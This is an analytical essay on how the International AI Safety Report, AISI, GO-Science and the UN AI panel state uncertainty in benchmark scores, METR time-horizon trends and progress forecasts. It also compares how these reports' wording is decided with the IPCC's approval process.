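For a large benchmark, however, the usual error bar would be almost invisible. Humanity's Last Exam has over 2,500 questions, and the best model in August 2025 answered about 26% of them correctly. Treating the questions as a random sample of similar ones gives a 95% margin of

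1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 2,500) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

The rise from below 5% is far too large for chance to explain, but other errors can be much larger than chance variation. The October update by Bengio and colleagues lists in its references an analysis by FutureHouse, a research organisation, whose title states that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are "likely wrong". The body text cites this analysis only for the statement that evaluations have "known shortcomings". It would have been better to include the 30% figure with the chart of progress on the exam.

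A model's benchmark score can also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Bengio's interim report records that GPT-4 scored 42.5% on MATH, a set of mathematical problems, and that other researchers later reached 84.3% with the same model. A chart with one point per model doesn't show this difference. According to the October update, rephrasing benchmark questions could lower performance by up to 65% for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

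The report's warnings about contamination, which happens when a model trains on a test's questions or answers, became more specific over time. The May 2024 edition said that developers had sometimes trained models on benchmark solutions by accident. The January 2025 edition repeated this but added that some systems had done well on mathematics problems whose solutions were not in their training data, so memorisation in some cases did not rule out reasoning in others. The October update reported that models reproduced word for word up to 35% of the text of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks.

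In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added that most developers neither track nor disclose contamination. This is a more serious qualification than the 35% figure, because people outside the companies know that some scores are too high but cannot tell which ones or by how much, so they cannot correct them.

The International AI Safety Report says less about saturation, when scores come too close to the maximum to show further progress. The January 2025 edition uses MATH as an example of rapid progress, with scores rising from about 5% in 2021 to 94.8% three years later. Its caveat is about whether such scores reflect real-world ability, and it doesn't mention that only about five points remained. The 2026 edition comes closer to addressing saturation by calling many common evaluations "outdated". It reports scores above 90% on undergraduate-level examinations and above 80% on the GPQA science questions,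 up from 70% in the January 2025 edition.

The first two editions of the International AI Safety Report said that experts disputed how far benchmarks reflect real understanding. The October update compared a success rate of over 60% on SWE-bench Verified with much lower results on other tests. The best AI agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer service simulation, 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm, and 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip. The 2026 edition called this difference between test scores and practical use the "evaluation gap" and said that testing before release often seems to overstate how useful a system is.

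Readers who know the direction of the gap can adjust a high score downward, but they can't calculate by how much. The web tasks differ from the software problems in much more than realism, so dividing 12 by 60 would not isolate its effect. To measure that effect, researchers would need to test the same kind of work under both artificial and realistic conditions.

### Results that arrived after the writing closed

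Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared in January, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, that were well above any previous model's on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a two-page Chair's note at the front and left the body unchanged. Footnotes in the key findings and executive summary point to the note wherever the new results mattered most, including at the statement that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid.

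Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. His admission that he underestimated progress is one of the most informative qualifications in the series because it helps readers judge how far to trust expert expectations, which the phrase "experts disagree" does not.

Bengio also cautioned that the results came from OpenAI, which had not yet released the model, and that no public information existed about how it performed on real, open-ended work. According to the chart's caption, some recent models, including o3, had benefited from better supporting software and more computation during the tests. Bengio concluded that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate", and that the results could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks.

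That conclusion shifts the emphasis towards faster progress without changing the official outlook. The body of the report had already allowed for every speed from slow to extremely rapid, so no result could have contradicted it. If the report had given a range for the best score a year ahead, for example, and o3 had clearly exceeded it, the forecast would have needed correcting, and readers would have learned from the correction.

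Nine months later, the team began publishing regular Key Updates to cover the most important developments between full editions. In the foreword to the October update, Bengio said that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication and that significant changes could happen within months or even weeks. That first update covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

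The October update reported what had changed but did not say which of the January projections still held. A one-page list marking earlier claims as confirmed, revised or withdrawn would have shown readers whether the writers still stood by their compute figures. The main benchmark chart in the 2026 edition ends in November 2025, three months before publication. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that reviews of AI capabilities, including theirs, are "static snapshots".

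### From three speeds to a forecast for 2030

Bengio's interim report contains the strongest statement of probability about the overall outlook, but attributes it to some experts, who considered a slowdown "by far most likely". Others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely, and the report added that there was no agreed method for predicting the pace. The interim report said that experts supported each of three possibilities: slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress. The January 2025 report said that the available evidence did too, which gives a minister no reason to prepare for one over another.

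In their October 2025 article introducing the update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that capabilities were "more likely to continue improving than to plateau". They reasoned that the size of the gains developers had made without larger training runs suggested that better techniques remained to be found. This is the only direct comparison of likelihoods, and it does not appear in the update itself.

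The report could use calibrated language when a source provided it. Its October update repeated a prediction by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective by 2027, and printed "95–100% confidence" in brackets. Under the UK's rules, that range is a probability and confidence is a separate rating, so the wording confuses the two. Readers could still see what "almost certainly" meant, unlike "likely" in the January compute projections.

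In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added an end date to the outlook. They considered it plausible that progress between then and 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. They also included the OECD's four scenarios and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute. Readers can try to measure "current rates", whereas "rapidly" in the earlier editions had no reference point. The new version also explicitly includes a plateau, while the lowest of the three speeds in the earlier editions was slow progress.

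The executive summary of the International AI Safety Report cited current trends and the hundreds of billions of dollars that developers had committed to data centres as evidence for continued progress. These commitments show what companies expect, but the companies could be wrong, and the report acknowledged that it was hard to predict whether capabilities would keep improving as quickly.

The report suggests that progress could accelerate if AI speeds up AI research. The 2026 edition reports that AI systems have discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. The January 2025 edition described an experiment in which AI agents did better than human experts on research engineering tasks when both had two hours or less, but worse when both had eight hours or more. These findings make acceleration credible, but the January 2025 edition also said that the effect on the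 overall pace of progress had received little study.

The suggested causes of a slowdown are shortages of data or energy, two of the constraints that the January 2025 edition had judged unlikely to stop compute growth before 2030. The statements are compatible, since an unlikely event can still be plausible. But the summary does not make clear whether concern about data and energy had grown or whether they were only examples.

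The report gives no probability for any of the three possibilities. It comes closest to ranking them in the introduction to the capabilities chapter, which says that sustained investment "is expected to drive continued capability progress through 2030". Like the October article, this implies that a complete plateau is less likely than some improvement. It doesn't rank the other possibilities, because capabilities would continue to progress whether the pace halved, stayed the same or doubled.

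## Did the error bars on AI task length reach official reports?

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report gives no odds on whether AI progress will slow, continue or accelerate. Bengio and colleagues did extend the trend in METR's time horizons, and wrote that if progress continues at its current rate, AI systems will be able to complete software engineering tasks that take people several days by 2030.

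METR publishes its horizons with a success rate, a 95% interval and a description of the tasks. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the measure's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise it is. The table compares METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 with official passages that cite METR's work. The top row uses the interval that Cotra gave with the 12-hour figure.

| Source | Estimate | Success rate | Interval in the text | Tasks | Warning |
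|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2026 | 12 hours | 50% | 5.3 to 66 hours | Mostly software | A horizon is not how long AI can work alone |
| Bengio, October 2025 update | 18 minutes to over 2 hours in a year | 50% | None | Software engineering and reasoning | AI does worse in some other domains |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026, chapter text | Several days by 2030 | 80% | None | Well-specified software tasks | 80% is too low for many jobs, and real work is messier |
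| Bengio and colleagues, 2026, chapter summary | Multiple days by 2030 | None | None | Well-scoped software tasks | Gains may not carry over to other domains |
| GO-Science, June 2026 | 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months | Around 50% | None | Software engineering | The result does not imply equal autonomy in the real world |

### Days or a month by 2030

In the October 2025 update, Bengio's team explained the 50% success rate in the body and repeated it in the summary box. The 2026 edition is less consistent. Its body text says that AI systems that complete 30-minute tasks about 80% of the time "could" complete tasks of several days by 2030 if their horizon keeps doubling every seven months. It adds that many professional settings need more than 80% reliability, and that reaching it may take innovations. The box that opens the chapter replaces "could" with "will be able to" and omits the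 success rate. Both passages include the condition that progress continues at its current rate, and both limit the claim to well-defined software tasks.

The missing success rate makes the chapter hard to follow. It also includes the OECD scenario in which progress continues, where AI in 2030 does many professional tasks that take people a month. A reader who compares that month with the box's "multiple days" could conclude that the OECD team expected much faster progress. Most of the difference actually comes from the success rate, because the OECD team calculated its task lengths at 50%. The edition gives current horizons of 2.5 hours at 50% success and about half an hour at 80%. Doubling every seven months for four years from the end of 2025 multiplies both by 2^(48/7), or about 116:

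50% success: 2.5 hours × 116 ≈ 290 hours, or 1.7 months of work

80% success: 0.5 hours × 116 ≈ 58 hours, or 7 eight-hour days

The phrase "multiple days" is vague enough to hold across the whole error bar on METR's long-run rate. Kwa and colleagues' interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, is based on horizons at 50% success, but horizons at 80% success grew at nearly the same pace, so the interval can be applied to the half-hour horizon too. At those rates, that horizon would reach between 34 and 223 hours by the start of 2030, or four to 28 working days.

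The phrase does not cover the projection when the trend is fitted to a different period. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon since late 2024. At that rate, a half-hour horizon would grow to nearly 1,400 hours in four years, or about eight months of work.

That estimate came out three months after the 2026 edition, but the October update had already suggested the same. Growth from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year means a doubling every 4.4 months or less. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, so the writers had reason to prefer six years of data, but they could also have stated what the past year's rate would imply. This would have taken little space. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, for example,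 fits two trends to the horizons and gives the dates from both. At 80% success, AI reaches month-long tasks in September 2028 on one fit and August 2030 on the other, and year-long tasks in January 2030 or August 2032.

One figure in the 2026 edition errs in the cautious direction. In a technical supplement, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models with 50% success at 2.5 hours fall below 25% at four hours. METR's S-shaped curve declines much more gently. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at 25 minutes and 50% of the time at 2.5 hours has a slope β of ln 4 / ln 6 ≈ 0.77, so at four hours its success rate should be

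1 / (1 + (4 / 2.5)^0.77) ≈ 41%

The lower figure may come from raw results on the few tasks of about that length. If so, it is noisy and needed an interval more than most figures did.

### What the UK's 12 hours leaves out

In its June 2026 scenarios report, GO-Science wrote that the horizon had risen from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, with "early signs this could rise to weeks-long tasks". It added a good caveat that the benchmark covers specific tasks, at partial reliability, and does not imply the same autonomy in real-world domains. But it did not explain in that passage that the hours measure how long the tasks take humans. Readers could easily conclude that the model works alone for 12 hours, which is the first misreading METR tries to correct in its January note.

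The interval would have changed readers' impression more than the caveat does. It runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than one working day to more than eight. If the true value is near the top of that range, the February model was already close to completing tasks that take weeks, but if it is near the bottom, those tasks are still a long way off.

The growth rate is also uncertain. An increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours is 180-fold, or one doubling every 3.1 months. The doubling time would be 3.6 months if the true horizon in February was 5.3 hours, and 2.3 months if it was 66 hours. The starting date matters even more. METR's January table gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the best horizon had barely moved in the year before GO-Science's comparison begins. Starting from GPT-4 gives a doubling time of 4.6 months.

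Omitting the interval matters more as models improve. In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and the upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. METR still called the intervals "very wide", and the upper end for Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, was 5.5 times the estimate.

GO-Science used the current estimate. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for the model, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, and lowered the figure in March when it corrected its curve fitting. AIgazine, an AI news site, printed the original interval but said it showed how much AI performance varies with task complexity. The interval actually shows how much the estimate might change if METR had selected different tasks. A range without an explanation can therefore also mislead. GO-Science could have written "12 hours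 (95% interval 5 to 66, because few test tasks are long enough)", which adds about a dozen words.

### How AISI measures the trend itself

AISI has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since the government set it up in 2023, so it doesn't depend on METR for its numbers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is its first public analysis of the results and uses task length in three ways.

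For software tasks, AISI set a minimum length and reported the success rate. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. This is a good way to present the result because anyone who quotes it has to include the success rate.

AISI applied METR's method to cybersecurity. It gave models self-contained problems, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a system, and asked experts to estimate how long each would take a person. The length of tasks that models completed with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

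AISI also used METR's horizons to estimate that open-source models lag behind closed ones by up to eight months. If horizons double every seven months, an eight-month lag is a 2.2-fold difference in task length. A twofold error in either model's horizon would almost erase or almost double that lag, and METR's intervals for single models are often wider than that.

AISI's report has an appendix on uncertainty, which is unusual among official documents on AI. AISI normally ran each task ten times per model and calculated a success rate for each task. Its error bars show the standard error of the mean,

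SEM = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the success rates across tasks and n is the number of tasks. Readers should not compare these bars directly with METR's. One standard error covers about 68% of the likely values, so a 95% interval from the same data would be almost twice as wide. The formula also treats every task as independent. If models tend to pass or fail related tasks together, the real uncertainty is larger, which is why METR resamples whole families of tasks.

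These error bars describe success rates. The chart's caption gives no interval for the cyber horizon, and the report hedges the horizon's growth rate only in words. The body gives a doubling time of roughly eight months "as an estimated upper bound", so growth may be faster. The appendix suggests one reason. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date, which makes the early models look better than they were at launch and flattens the curve.

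The executive summary omits the upper bound. It says the length of cyber tasks doubles "roughly every eight months", and opens with the broader claim that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, omits the upper bound and the 50% success rate, although it refers to "some cyber tasks". Anyone who read only these short versions missed the warning that the estimate was likely to be too slow.

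### From eight months to 4.7, and then faster

In the May 2026 post, AISI said it had cut the estimate almost in half in February, and that two new models had since exceeded the new trend too.

| Date of AISI's estimate | Cyber doubling time | Period | Success rate | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | Early 2023 to mid-2025, in the published report | 50% and 80% | An upper bound |
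| February 2026 | 4.7 months | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.1 to 5.0 months if any one model is left out |
| May 2026 | No new figure | Adds Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | 80% | "Unclear" whether this is a new, faster trend |

A horizon that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold in a year, compared with 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. AISI's February estimate was internal, so the eight-month doubling time was the only public figure for three months.

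AISI described the change as an acceleration, but some of it probably comes from the choice of window. The older estimate goes back to early 2023, while the newer one starts when developers introduced reasoning models. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, did similar work with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Moving the starting date cut Lyptus's figure by 42%, and AISI's fell by 41% between its two estimates. This is still evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but not that it sped up between November and February. AISI could have separated the two by fitting both windows to the same data.

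In most other respects, the May post is the most candid official account of a time horizon. AISI explained that its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 means the model, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the test. The chart shows 50% and 95% bands for each model, which AISI calculated by resampling tasks and runs 1,000 times. AISI had timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

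The post also describes the limits of the test. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. With so few failures to fit, the upper bands for these models are very wide. Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit is low compared with the up to 100 million tokens that AISI allowed in its simulated attacks on company networks. The horizons therefore depend on the token limit AISI chose, and quoting them without it understates what the models can do.

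### Whether the earlier ranges allowed for the surprise

The words "upper bound" in December would have been wrong only if the trend had been slower, so the later results don't contradict them. But they didn't indicate how much faster growth might be.

AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months looks like an error bar on the February estimate but answers a narrower question. AISI left out each model in turn and refitted the trend, which shows that no single model was responsible for the result. The range does not show where the next model should fall. For a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, the variance of that prediction is

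σ² × [1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here σ is the typical scatter of models around the line, n is the number of models, x is the new model's release date, and x̄ is the average of the earlier dates. The 1 in the brackets represents the new model's own scatter, which a range for the slope doesn't include. The last term grows quickly as the new model's date moves beyond the data.

Suppose five models came out at even intervals over a year and typically fell within a factor of 1.5 of the line. For a model released six months later, the expression in brackets is 2.8, and the 95% range extends almost ninefold in either direction. These numbers are illustrative, because AISI did not publish its scatter, but they suggest that a forecast range based on so few models would have included some very large jumps. AISI did warn that it had few models to fit, and called the exponential curve "not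 a future prediction, nor a fixed law". But it did not give a range for the next model, which ministers could have used for planning.

Even a prediction range assumes that the old trend still holds, and METR's software results suggest it didn't. *The Customer Is the Builder* compares eight later frontier models with the trend from earlier ones. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, and the median horizon was 3.6 times the prediction. At seven months per doubling, that puts them about 13 months ahead of the trend. If each model independently had an even chance of landing above the trend, the chance of all eight doing so would be 1 in 256. The models aren't independent, because developers share techniques and METR tests them on the same tasks, but random scatter around an unchanged trend is still a poor explanation for a miss that large and consistent.

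### Which qualifications travel best

Every official passage, including the summaries, states that the estimates cover only software or cyber tasks. The detailed accounts also give the success rate, but the 2026 edition's chapter box and the summary of AISI's report omit it. None of the passages that cite METR's time horizons gives METR's intervals in its text or compares two fitting windows.

Readers of projections need nearly the reverse of this. For Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate and the interval each make a ten- to twelvefold difference. The fitting window makes a more than twentyfold difference over a two-year projection, and that difference grows with each further year. The domain limit can matter even more, as METR's tests of computer use showed, but the official warnings about other domains include no number, so readers know they should discount the result but not by how much.

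Reports probably keep the domain and success rate more often than the error bars because those two are part of what a time horizon means. A drafter who explains the measure has to include them, and drops them only when shortening the explanation, but can explain it without giving an interval. The fitting window, the period of data used to estimate the doubling time, is even easier to miss. An analyst chooses it before calculating the doubling time, and someone who copies "every seven months" from a paper sees no sign that there was a choice. A report could fix this without any statistical work by stating that horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every four months since late 2024, and giving the projection for each.

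## Who decides the wording of an international AI science report?

The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses "could" in a chapter's text and "will be able to" in that chapter's summary for the same claim about multi-day tasks by 2030. Under the series' published rules, its Chair, Yoshua Bengio, had the authority to require "could" in both places. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments must accept every line of the summary for policymakers. The United Nations' new scientific panel on AI published its first report in July 2026 without a public rule for settling disagreements among its 40 members.

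### The Chair's final say

The mandate for the AI Safety Report dates from the last day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records that the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair the report. It was to summarise existing research without making policy recommendations, and a panel of government representatives would advise on it.

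The detailed rules followed three months later, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give the Chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version". The Chair also appoints senior advisers. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the 2026 edition. Its advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Arvind Narayanan, a critic of inflated claims who had also commented on the UK's 2023 discussion paper. Contributors share the credit, but the rules give none of them a veto. Narayanan's inclusion is evidence that a sceptic could comment, but not that he accepts any particular projection.

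These rules covered only the interim report and the first full edition, and the UK promised to review them before any later editions. A notice about the panel that advises Bengio, updated in July 2025, still described the same way of handling disputes, so the 2026 edition probably followed similar rules.

A secretariat at the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute that Bengio advises, runs the process. Its staff convene the advisory panel, collect comments and coordinate edits. The rules also ask them to advise the Chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. They can't overrule him, but a success rate or an interval is most likely to seem unnecessary when the text is being adapted for policymakers, so their advice may matter more for hedges than any government's. The UK has closer ties to the report than other countries do. It agreed to provide the secretariat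 until the report finds a permanent home, it owns the copyright in the first two versions, and the 2026 edition has a UK government publication number.

The UK government's introduction to the January 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues said there was "no industry or government influence over the content". That can't be literally true, because the same introduction mentions valuable input from industry leaders and says the Chair and writers included feedback "where needed". It would be more defensible to say that no company or government could require a change. Bengio's website makes roughly this claim about the 2026 edition, whose summary says the independent experts "collectively had full discretion". But "collectively" is misleading, because the published rules describe no vote among the experts and give the Chair the final say.

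### What a government's nominee can do

Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN can each nominate someone to the advisory panel. The July 2025 membership list for Bengio's report includes several professors and many officials, among them the chief scientific adviser of the UK's technology department and a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce. Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer.

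The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The Chair and secretariat try to bring members to a consensus, and if they fail, the Chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or appendix.

Suppose the draft calls it "likely" that compute will keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and a nominee thinks this is too confident. The nominee can argue for "possible", but the Chair can keep "likely". If the nominee insists, the report adds a footnote that one country's expert rejects the claim. This preserves disagreement well, because the claim keeps its wording and readers learn who objected. But it depends on nominees being willing to object in public. Only panel members, not senior advisers, have the right to a footnote, although the rules do require the report to explain where and why the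 wider expert community disagrees.

Government support for the report is easy to overstate because the panel's role is limited. The 2026 edition describes the panel as giving technical feedback only, but *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) describes the report as "backed by" the panel.

### The missing American nominee

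The most prominent reservation about the 2026 edition is the absence of the US from its list of contributors. The July 2025 membership list had places for 33 nominees, including one from the US. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues credits 32, from the three international organisations and 29 countries, with only the US missing.

Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. American officials may have objected to something in the text, or they may have been avoiding international agreements in general, since the US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. If they disputed a projection, a footnote would have shown readers which one and why, but their refusal to sign gives readers no reason to doubt any particular sentence.

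The US also withdrew something short of an endorsement, since a nominee's name on the 2025 edition had not meant that the US government agreed with its wording. The refusal did not stop publication or, as far as anyone can tell from the finished text, weaken the report's outlook to 2030.

Other governments have used the report without having approved it. Australia's industry department introduced the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues on its website and named the Australian nominee. The department kept the report's main hedge by repeating all three possibilities for progress to 2030, though this is only one example.

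### How governments approve IPCC summaries

The UK government said its rules for the AI report were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, but they didn't include the IPCC's most distinctive practice. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) says that IPCC scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, while governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers.

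Approval takes place in a plenary session, where delegates go through the summary line by line with the scientists who wrote it. They have to reach a consensus, so one determined government can hold up a sentence. Suppose each of the IPCC's 195 member governments had an independent 2% chance of rejecting a given sentence. The chance that all of them would accept it is

0.98¹⁹⁵ ≈ 2%

With 30 governments, the figure would be 55%. Real governments object in groups, which raises the chance of agreement, and delegates usually rewrite a sentence before they drop it. Still, almost any contested sentence will need rewriting under a consensus rule with that many members.

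Sometimes governments can't agree on how to reword a passage, so they delete it. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's 2014 report on limiting emissions. He said governments would agree to the matching section of the summary only after removing almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples. Deleting a claim also deletes its hedges, and a reader of the summary can't tell that there was a dispute.

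In a 2016 study, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of IPCC summaries and found that government review and approval normally made them longer, by 17% to 53% across recent assessment reports. The exceptions were politically sensitive passages on which delegates could not agree. The study also found the finished summaries about as readable as other professionally edited ones, which counts against the common complaint that negotiation makes them impenetrable. The added text could be conditions and caveats, but it could equally be examples or findings that particular countries wanted to see, so the increase in length alone doesn't show that the summaries were better hedged.

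Approval can make a summary more careful, but it can also remove claims. Delegates who dislike a claim can ask for a caveat, which is added if nobody objects. If they can't agree on a caveat, the summary may omit the claim. That is worse for readers than an awkward sentence, because they can adjust for a claim that looks too weak or too strong but can't recover one that was left out.

### Linking a summary to its evidence

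The IPCC uses what it calls traceable accounts to limit the damage from negotiation. Mastrandrea and colleagues, whose guidance also sets out the IPCC's scales for likelihood and confidence, ask authors to record in the chapters how they reached each rating. Statements in the summary end with the numbers of the relevant chapter sections. A reader who doubts a "likely" rating can look up the section, see which studies the authors relied on and how far those studies agree, and judge whether the rating is fair.

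These links also help the scientists in the plenary session. If a delegate proposes to weaken a finding, the scientists can point to the linked section and ask whether the new wording still matches it. The links don't help with deletions, because a deleted sentence leaves readers no link to follow.

In an AI report, a traceable account for METR's time horizons would need only the success rate, the set of tasks, the uncertainty interval, the period used for the trend, and the reason for choosing that period. If the 2026 AI Safety Report had linked its chapter summary to such an account, an editor checking "multiple days" against it would have found that the summary omitted the 80% success rate.

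### A UN panel without a published decision rule

In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, governments promised a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325 (Onmanorama, 2026). The panel's 40 members serve for three years and are meant to be independent of any government, institution or company (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). Bengio also chairs this panel, with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

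Negotiators disagreed over how independent the panel should be from governments. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. He recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides agreed more readily that the panel should be protected from large technology companies, though four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones.

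The governments never agreed on detailed principles for how the panel should work, so they passed a vague resolution that left its rules of procedure open, whereas at the IPCC a plenary of all member governments sets such rules. The vague resolution did not always produce what the negotiators had intended. According to Oweke, they didn't want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to provide the secretariat, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the secretariat was in that office by July 2026.

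The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July, four months after the panel first met. A disclaimer near the front states that the panel had "full discretion" over what to include. Bengio's website uses almost the same phrase, but the AI Safety Report has a Chair who can settle any dispute, whereas the UN panel's discretion belongs to 40 people. The disclaimer explains only that they reached "a broad consensus" and that nobody is expected to endorse every point. It describes their agreement as broad "but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous".

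Readers can't tell whether a broad consensus means 39 members out of 40 or 27. That matters most for the claims where a hedge is most useful. If 13 members thought a projection was too confident, readers would want to know, but the disclaimer would cover 13 objections as easily as one. Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and explain how it treats minority positions. Virginia Dignum, one of those colleagues, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism doesn't come from opponents of the idea.

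| | AI Safety Report | IPCC | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word on the summary? | The Chair | Governments, by consensus, with the authors present | The 40 members |
| What can governments do? | Nominate people who comment on drafts | Review drafts and approve each line of the summary | Appoint the members |
| What happens if people disagree? | The Chair decides, and nominees can ask for a note | Delegates negotiate until they agree or drop the text | No published rule |
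| How often does a full report appear? | About once a year | Every six to seven years | Once a year |

Before the General Assembly acted, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise intended to encourage political support. An advisory council could change the report's wording if two-thirds of its members approved each amendment. The council would aim for consensus on the final report but could also approve it by a two-thirds vote, and the proposal allowed notes of dissent.

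A two-thirds rule would prevent a few governments from deleting a finding, which is an advantage over the IPCC's method. But it would also allow a large majority to change "likely" to "possible" for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The notes of dissent would be essential in that case, because without them readers would mistake the result of a vote for a scientific judgement.

### Uncertainty in the UN panel's first report

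The UN report's executive summary has one numerical projection of an AI trend. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, the panel wrote, AI agents "will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks".

This passage is the first official account of time horizons to give two doubling times. Seven months matches METR's trend since 2019, and four months is close to the trend since 2024. The panel didn't explain this, so "four to seven months" looks like an error bar on one measurement when it is more likely a choice between two periods. Over four years, the faster rate produces about 35 times as much growth as the slower one. The word "soon" obscures this difference, but that does little harm to the claim as worded, because AI would go from 12-hour tasks in early 2026 to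 tasks of two working weeks (80 hours) in about 11 months at the faster rate and 19 months at the slower one. The summary also omits the success rate, which is a more serious problem.

The panel explains the causes of error in benchmark scores better than it indicates how large the errors might be. It reports that top scores rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months on Humanity's Last Exam, and from 36% in 2023 to around 95% on the GPQA science questions, but it gives no uncertainty intervals for these figures. The next section warns about contamination, saturation and models that recognise when they are being tested. The warning about saturation applies directly to the 95% on GPQA a page earlier, and the panel could have said so.

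The United Nations report lists possible trajectories under "short-term", "medium-term" and "long-term", but gives no dates for them. The long-term list includes self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology". It gives no conditions or probabilities and no alternative in which progress stalls, although a shortage of energy and good data is listed just above as an obstacle to steady progress. Five months earlier, the other report that Bengio chairs had set out three alternatives to 2030. The two reports share at least three other contributors (Balaraman Ravindran, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf), so the difference is probably due more to time and format than to what the experts believe. Because of this overlap, a judgement found in both reports shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

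The panel showed disagreement best in its section on economics. It conservatively estimates that AI will add less than 1% to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. Intermediate forecasts put GDP 5% to 7% higher over the same period, and in one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel also cited a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, and added in a footnote that they disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, not about whether AI would advance. The footnote is unusually informative because a finance minister can see from it which question to investigate.

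Unfortunately, the survey's main figure has two meanings. In the text, 1.2% a year is AI's contribution to productivity growth in the US. In the footnote, 1.2% is productivity growth as a whole. If AI alone added 1.2% a year, the total over ten years would be

1.012¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 12.7%

which is more than twelve times the conservative estimate. If 1.2% includes growth from every cause, AI's share could be small, and the experts might not be far from the conservative view at all.

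The executive summary omits other qualifications that appear in the chapters. According to the chapter on economics, roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that had not existed in 1940. The summary gives the figure as "over 60% of jobs", changes the year to 1945, and does not mention the US. According to the chapter on science, automated laboratories increased data throughput in materials research more than tenfold. The summary describes this as a tenfold increase in "the speed of materials discovery", though collecting data ten times as fast may not mean finding useful materials ten times as fast. Unlike the chapters, the summary has no numbered references, so its readers would have to search the chapters to find the original claims.

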